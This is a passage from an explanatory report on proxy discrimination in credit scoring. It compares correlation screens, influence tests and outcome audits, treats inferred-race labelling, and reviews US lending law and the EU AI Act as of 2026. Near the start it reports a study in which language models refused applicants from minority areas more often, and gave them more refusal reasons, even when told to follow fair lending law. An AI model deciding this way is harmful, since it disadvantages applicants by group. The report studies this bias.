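These figures compare areas, not groups. Suppose 60% of Hispanic applicants and 40% of others lived in areas like the Hispanic ones in New York. By the product rule, a difference of about 21 points between areas would then add about 4 points to the gap between the two groups' refusal rates. In a fully segregated city, it would add about 21 points.

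Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to comply with fair lending law, disregard the neighbourhood figures, or act as a compliance examiner. None of the three reduced the gaps consistently, and some made them larger. Even Mistral was not entirely neutral. When it refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority area, which could leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

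### A proxy without a measured gap

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, found the opposite combination in 30,000 credit records from Taiwan. They could predict a client's gender from the other inputs with a score of up to 0.65, on the same scale as Ceccon and colleagues' proxy strength. But by the usual measures, the predictions of default barely differed between men and women in any of the twelve set-ups, which varied the model, the inputs and the way of balancing the data.

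Navya and colleagues conclude that the models have a bias that standard audits miss. In support, they report that age and marital status influenced predictions more for women than for men. Such influences could cancel out, as they did for classifier Z, and some women might be worse off even though the averages match. But a score of 0.65 shows only that the inputs contain some information about gender. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) states that predicting a protected attribute from the other inputs establishes the potential for proxy discrimination but does not measure its extent.

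The small gaps are not conclusive either. The models were 76% to 78% accurate on data where about 75% of clients did not default. A model that predicted no default for anyone would be almost as accurate and would have no gap, like the German credit model that approved everyone. Navya and colleagues balanced the training data to discourage this, but we cannot tell from the accuracy figures alone whether it worked.

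## Testing attributes by correlation and testing decisions by outcome

The inputs to the Taiwanese credit models partly revealed gender, but the predictions showed almost no gender gap. A lender would therefore find something to investigate if it tested the inputs, but not if it tested the decisions.

These two checks roughly match two theories in US discrimination law. **Disparate treatment** means basing a decision on the protected attribute or a stand-in for it. **Disparate impact** means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. A lender accused of disparate impact can defend the rule as a business necessity, and the accuser can reply that another rule would meet the same need with less harm to the group.

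### Screening inputs before there is a model

Sharma cites research by Black and colleagues on how US institutions look for proxies. Staff review each input partly by judgement and partly by checking whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Nobody has settled how strong a correlation puts an input on the red list, and Black and colleagues found that regulators had offered no "concrete, crispy, guidance". Correlation isn't the only criterion, since reviewers generally accept credit scores even though they clearly differ between demographic groups.

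Screening has the practical advantage that a lender can do it before training a model or making any decisions. It also addresses disparate treatment, which a small gap does not rule out. Suppose a lender refuses ten people because an input reveals their national origin, and approves ten others of the same origin whom it would normally refuse. The gap does not change, but the first ten were still refused because of their origin.

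The same problem has come up in US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy is to bring disparate impact cases only when the overall result of a selection process is unequal. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that this policy does not bind private plaintiffs, who can challenge one step of the process even if the overall result is equal.

### What makes an attribute a proxy

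Screening for proxies requires a definition of "proxy", and Tschantz found that researchers use the word in several incompatible ways. Some call an attribute a proxy if it can predict the protected attribute, an ability Tschantz calls "capacity". Others also require that the model uses the attribute, that decisions differ between groups, or that the model uses the attribute *because* it predicts the protected one. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that "proxy discrimination" covers a cluster of related concerns.

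Capacity alone is a weak test, because almost any interesting attribute has some correlation with race. The result depends on the population measured. In one of Tschantz's examples, an attribute is unrelated to the protected attribute in the world as a whole, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. A hiring tool sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta could pass or fail depending on which population is chosen. The result also depends on the other inputs, because the language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better when the country they live in is known.

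A strong correlation can also be irrelevant. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is associated with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race in a test that predicts the disease.

The US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma reports it, avoids this problem. It counts an input as a proxy only if the input predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. The gene variant is not a proxy by this definition, because it predicts the disease directly. The area in the example of the biased loan officers is one, because the officers ignored it and it helped predict their decisions only by revealing group. In that case

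phi of A and D = (phi of A and P) × (phi of P and D)

which for the original city is 0.20 × −0.41 = −0.08. The area would remain a proxy in the more segregated city, where its correlation with group is 0.60. The definition therefore depends on how the three correlations fit together, not on how strong the correlation between area and group is.

Sharma objects that this makes an input's status depend on what the model predicts. That dependence seems reasonable, since the gene variant could be a legitimate input for predicting anaemia and a proxy for race in predicting loan repayment. But it means that a lender cannot apply the definition without outcome data. A more serious difficulty is that few inputs are purely legitimate or purely proxies. Even a postcode probably contains some information about default apart from race, as Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy*, and in most cases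 nobody can separate that information from the information about race.

*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a stricter screen, the Input Accountability Test. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that relates to the target, such as repayment, and a remainder. The input fails if the remainder correlates with the protected attribute. For a linear split, an input passes only if

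phi of A and P = (phi of A and D) × (phi of D and P)

An area whose correlation with group is 0.20 passes the test if its correlation with repayment is −0.50 and the correlation between group and repayment is −0.40, because the product of the last two is 0.20. If both groups repay equally often, that product is zero, and any input that correlates with group fails. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass. If they failed, the test could end individual pricing of loans.

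### Checking whether the model uses the attribute

An auditor who has the finished model can check whether an input both correlates with group membership and affects decisions. Tschantz attributes a definition of this kind to Datta and colleagues. To test for influence, the auditor changes one input, holds the others fixed and sees whether the output changes. The auditor can then neutralise the input, for instance by giving everyone its average value, and measure the gap between groups again. The change shows how much of the gap comes from the model's use of that input.

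The correlation test and the outcome test give different answers for four lenders with the same 1,000 applicants. The first lender chooses by lottery. The second looks only at income and approves 40% of protected applicants and 60% of the others. The third uses classifier X, which considers only the area, and the fourth uses classifier Z, which considers both area and income.

| Lender | Phi of area and group | Does the area affect decisions? | Gap | Gap with the area's effect removed |
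|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0.20 | No | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Classifier X | 0.20 | Yes | −0.08 | 0 |
| Classifier Z | 0.20 | Yes | +0.04 | +0.167 |

Screening the area by its correlation with group gives the same result for all four. Measuring the gap flags the income-only lender and classifier X, but misses the area's harm under classifier Z, where income more than offsets it. Testing for influence flags X and Z but not the income-only lender, which has the largest gap. Only the last two columns together show that the area disadvantages protected applicants by 8 percentage points under X and nearly 13 under Z.

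Some training methods give at least a little weight to every input, so under these tests nearly every input that correlates with group membership will count as a proxy in use. Tschantz suggests that auditors start with the largest effects. Retraining the model without an input measures something different from neutralising that input in a fixed model, because the retrained model can shift its weight to other inputs.

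### Comparing the model with an alternative

The test under disparate impact law is whether a lender could have met its needs with less harm, which neither a correlation nor a gap between groups can show. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) turns this test into a rule that a proxy should be removed if the model loses no accuracy without it.

In Fagan's example, a bank is not allowed to consider marital status, but divorced people default more often. The bank's model predicts default perfectly from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, these two facts lose all their predictive value, which shows they were only proxies for divorce. If the statistician then finds that military service predicts default equally well and is unrelated to marital status, the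 bank should use military service instead. Fagan admits that such a replacement is unlikely.

The statistician's check, a common one, compares models trained with and without the protected attribute. It treats an input as a proxy if the model relies on it less once the attribute is available. Tschantz warns that the check can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Ridge regression, a standard method, splits the weight equally between them, so each looks like a proxy for the other. The lasso, another standard method, may give all the weight to either one.

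Fagan's rule is hard to object to when removing a proxy really leaves accuracy unchanged, since the bank gives up nothing. When removal reduces accuracy, Fagan mostly leaves the trade-off to lawmakers. But small differences in accuracy probably reflect measurement technique, so Fagan suggests the law could cap a model's total "proxy power" and adjust the cap with experience.

However, a model that relies less on a proxy does not necessarily have a smaller gap. In the discussion of errors, case three was as accurate as case one and followed the area more closely, but had no gap. Comparing the gaps directly is safer if the aim is to reduce unequal results.

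Such comparisons can show that a training penalty could remove most of the gap in Zhao and Gordon's original model with little loss of accuracy. Measuring the original model's gap alone would not reveal this. A lender may still refuse to adopt the alternative. Sharma reports the argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its "business objective", which the lender defines.

It is also unclear who should search for a better model. The lender knows its own model best but has little reason to look hard. Fagan would leave the burden on plaintiffs, provided they get access to data for testing.

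### The case for testing outcomes

Gillis thinks checking inputs is a mistake. The "input fallacy" is the belief that controlling an algorithm's inputs can make it non-discriminatory. Using the Boston mortgage records from the earlier study with Spiess, Gillis predicted two attributes protected in US lending from the other variables. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the predictions scored 0.84 for whether applicants were older than the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status. The variables used to make these predictions were mostly traditional credit variables, and Gillis expects newer kinds of data, such as shopping histories, to reveal more.

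Deleting the closest proxies does not solve this, as the earlier study found. Gillis also argues that intuition is a poor guide to which inputs are proxies, and reports that ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postcodes did. That result is doubtful because the accuracy scores printed beside it indicate the opposite, but the general argument does not depend on it.

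Gillis also gives an example in which hiding race makes predictions less equal. Suppose ability is equally common in both groups, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. For illustration, take 100 people from each group, 50 of them able. Able people repay 90% of the time and the others 50%, so each group repays 70% of the time. All the able white people went to college, but only 25 of the able minority people did. Nobody else went.

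A model that uses only college attendance predicts a 90% chance of repayment for graduates. For everyone else it predicts 58%, the average for white and minority non-graduates combined. Its average prediction is therefore 74% for white people and 66% for minority people. A model that also uses race predicts 63% for minority people without a degree, which is their actual repayment rate, and its average prediction is 70% for both racial groups.

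An input that revealed race perfectly would have the same effect as race itself. It would be the strongest possible redline attribute, and a screen would certainly flag it, yet including it would remove a difference of 8 percentage points. Gillis doesn't claim this is typical. The effect could be the opposite if race were directly related to default, and Gillis argues that nobody can tell which will happen by looking at the inputs.

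Gillis thinks allowing only pre-approved inputs is no safer. If regulators approve only traditional inputs, lenders can't use newer data to assess people without a formal credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities. The traditional inputs can also continue to act as proxies.

Gillis proposes testing outcomes instead. After the lender chooses its inputs and trains its model, a regulator applies the model to hypothetical borrowers and examines the prices it would charge them. To decide whether differences in price amount to discrimination, the regulator asks whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether the differences are larger or smaller than under some baseline, such as the lender's previous method. Because an automated pricing rule exists before anyone borrows, the regulator can run this test before the lender makes a loan, which removes much of the practical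 advantage of screening.

The argument against relying on screens is convincing, but the proposed test leaves some hard choices open. Gillis deliberately sets no threshold for discrimination. The regulator has to decide which borrowers are similar, and this raises the same dispute as choosing explanatory attributes. The measured gap also depends on the set of hypothetical borrowers. Classifier X's gap would be three times as large with applicants from the more segregated city.

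### Audits that have to guess race

Outcome tests also require data on group membership, which many lenders don't have. The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each group, it multiplies the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to the group by the share of the group who live in the person's area, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are from the protected group, and 60% of the protected group and 40% of others live in the area. The probability that a resident with that surname is from the protected group is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%.

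Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine what happens when auditors treat proxy race labels as people's actual race. Each labelled group includes some people from other groups, so its measured result mixes theirs in. This can greatly shrink the measured differences between groups even if most labels are right.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are protected, and a lender approves 40% of them and 60% of the others. The true gap is −0.20. The method labels 93.5% of people correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan:

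| | Labelled protected | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|
| Actually protected | 80 | 20 |
| Actually other | 45 | 855 |
| Approved | 59 of 125 (47%) | 521 of 875 (60%) |

The measured gap is only −0.12, because more than a third of the people with the "protected" label belong to the other group.

Labeling mistakes that are related to the decisions can instead make the measured gap larger than the true gap. If an auditor of classifier X labeled everyone in the redlined area as protected and everyone elsewhere as not protected, the auditor would measure a gap of −0.40, five times the true gap of −0.08, because the labels and the decisions both depend on the area.

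Xin and colleagues found this kind of connection in real data when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums in their postcodes. The labelling errors varied with each postcode's racial mix and economic conditions, and were still related to prices after the researchers adjusted for other factors. As a result, estimates based on inferred race could be either smaller or larger than those based on self-reported race. Their review of earlier mortgage studies also found errors in both directions. Despite this, Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance to insurers contemplate using inferred race.

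Inferred labels are also a poor basis for correcting a model. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number without access to the protected attribute. A common shortcut is to estimate each person's group and adjust the predictions as if the estimate were true. The paper reports that this generally fails to equalize predictions across groups, and in its illustration the original gap remained. The paper's own method, which uses each person's probability of belonging to a group instead of assigning them to one, did equalize the predictions.

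The shortcut fails for the lender with 1,000 applicants. If the lender raised the chance of approval by 12 percentage points for everyone labelled protected, its audit would show almost no gap. The true gap would still be about −0.11, because the increase would miss 20 protected applicants and go to 45 applicants who are not protected.

### The law in December 2026

The US federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation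 B Overhaul* reports that the rule deletes the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the act and states that the act does not allow disparate impact claims. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026.

According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the bureau argues that the act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes, and that the old regulation relied solely on legislative history. NCLC replies that the bureau is contradicting 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. When the rule came out, Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it was unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading.

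The bureau had already changed its enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Neither a prediction gap nor a correlation between postcode and race is direct evidence of intent. But a lender that picks a redline attribute to exclude a group is still discriminating intentionally. Fagan quotes the line "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly" from the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions.

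Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate impact still applies to most home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and to other loans under some state laws. The bureau's rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans, where the gaps were already hard to measure.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its use of a redline attribute and other claims. Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which the attorney general alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. This rate might not count as a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition, because it may well help predict whether a college's former students repay, but the allegation concerned its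 effect on the groups.

The European Union's AI Act classes assessments of creditworthiness as high-risk, as the original 2021 proposal did, Gillis notes. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, under strict conditions, so they may not have to guess it. The article does not specify a maximum correlation or a maximum gap.
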